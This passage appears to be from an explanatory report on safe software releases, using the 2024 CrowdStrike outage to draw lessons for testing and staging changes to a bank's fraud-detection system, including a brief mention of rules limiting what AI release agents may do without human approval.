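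At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many others had already crashed. CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO* reports that the update disrupted air travel, health care and business around the world, and that experts have called it the largest IT outage ever. Ten days after the release, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its previous level.

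CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between files of this type, which had 21 fields to match, and the software, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and in earlier files, the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The new file required a specific match in that field, so the software tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it was designed as if the software supplied 21 values.

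CrowdStrike trusted the new file partly because four earlier releases of this type had worked. But none of them had used the last field, so they provided no evidence about it. A bank would make the same mistake if it trusted a fraud system to handle foreign currencies because a million payments in pounds had gone through without trouble.

Releasing the update to a small group first would probably have caught the fault, and would have delayed everyone else by perhaps an hour. An affected computer crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of communication between programs, so computers in the first group would probably have started crashing within minutes. CrowdStrike describes the update as part of "regular operations", intended to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The file went through the fast process because of its type, though nothing in CrowdStrike's account suggests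 it was urgent.

CrowdStrike has since changed its software to check how many values it has before reading them, and its tests now try a specific match in every field. A CrowdStrike vice president told a US House subcommittee that the company now releases Rapid Response Content to gradually larger groups of computers, according to SecurityWeek. The company monitors each group before moving to the next and can withdraw a faulty file.

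By July 2025, customers could set different schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical systems, or keep a computer on a particular version of the content. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the software can detect repeated crashes and automatically switch a computer to safe mode. These descriptions come from the company itself. Customers now face a similar trade-off, because postponing updates leaves them less protected against new attacks in the meantime.

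### Getting evidence sooner

The bank can shorten its tests without losing much protection by running a small replay automatically after every change. Three months of payments contain about 9,000 frauds. Replaying those with 20,000 genuine payments and the bank's past incidents would take about five minutes on a system that scores 100 payments a second. Replaying all 90 million payments would take more than ten days at that speed, so the bank would do that only for versions close to release, and use more computers. It still needs to keep some recent payments away from developers for the final test.

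Faster development can also overload the later stages. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to review its quality controls and change its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. A bank whose developers produce twice as many changes needs to check that its reviewers and rollback procedure can handle the volume.

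Harvey recommends making each change as small as possible, because small changes are easier to understand and recover from. This works well when tests take minutes, but if every change needs a 30-day live trial and the bank runs the trials one after another, ten small changes would take 300 days. The bank should test small changes separately in replay, then combine compatible ones for the live trial.

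Some adjustments don't need a new trial, because the bank can approve a range in advance. It might test hold thresholds from 0.87 to 0.93 and let the manager on duty choose any value in between. If a new scam appears on a Saturday night, the manager can lower the threshold immediately. The approval should expire when the model changes.

Baqar and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents that manage software releases. If an agent's stated confidence is above 0.8, their rules let it roll back a trial version without human approval. The rules never let it release software with a known critical security flaw. If the checking code itself fails, a person decides. Baqar and colleagues describe the results of their web-software case study as production-like but anonymised or simulated, so the study is weak evidence of how much time a bank would save. A bank should base its limits on measured error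 rates rather than a model's stated confidence.

Reversible changes can go through a faster process, as long as the bank defines them narrowly.

| Change to the fraud system | Suitable process | Approximate time |
|---|---|---:|
| Move the threshold within the approved range | The manager on duty decides, and software records the change | Minutes |
| Add a temporary rule that holds at most 200 payments a day | Small replay, then an hour on 10% of payments | Two hours |
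| Release payments that the old system would hold | Full replay, shadow mode and limited live release | Weeks |
| Replace the language model | All stages, with a new threshold | Weeks or months |

The temporary rule qualifies because staff can release a held payment, although some customers may still miss a deadline. It should expire after two days unless someone renews it, so that emergency rules don't accumulate. However urgent the rule is, staff should first try it on 10% of payments, because an hour may be enough to reveal that it holds far too many.

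For larger changes, the bank can start a very small live release while other tests are still running. US guidance on conventional models similarly accepts limited use before validation is complete. In the original example, starting a 1% release a month early has an expected cost of £10,000 (5% of 1% of £20 million). A sound system would bring in about £14,000 on that 1% of payments over the month. The evidence is worth much more, because the bank gains about £1.4 million on average if the early start lets it finish testing 30 days sooner. This is safe only if the system has already passed its replay and basic safety checks, and the early release has the same caps on share and value as any other.
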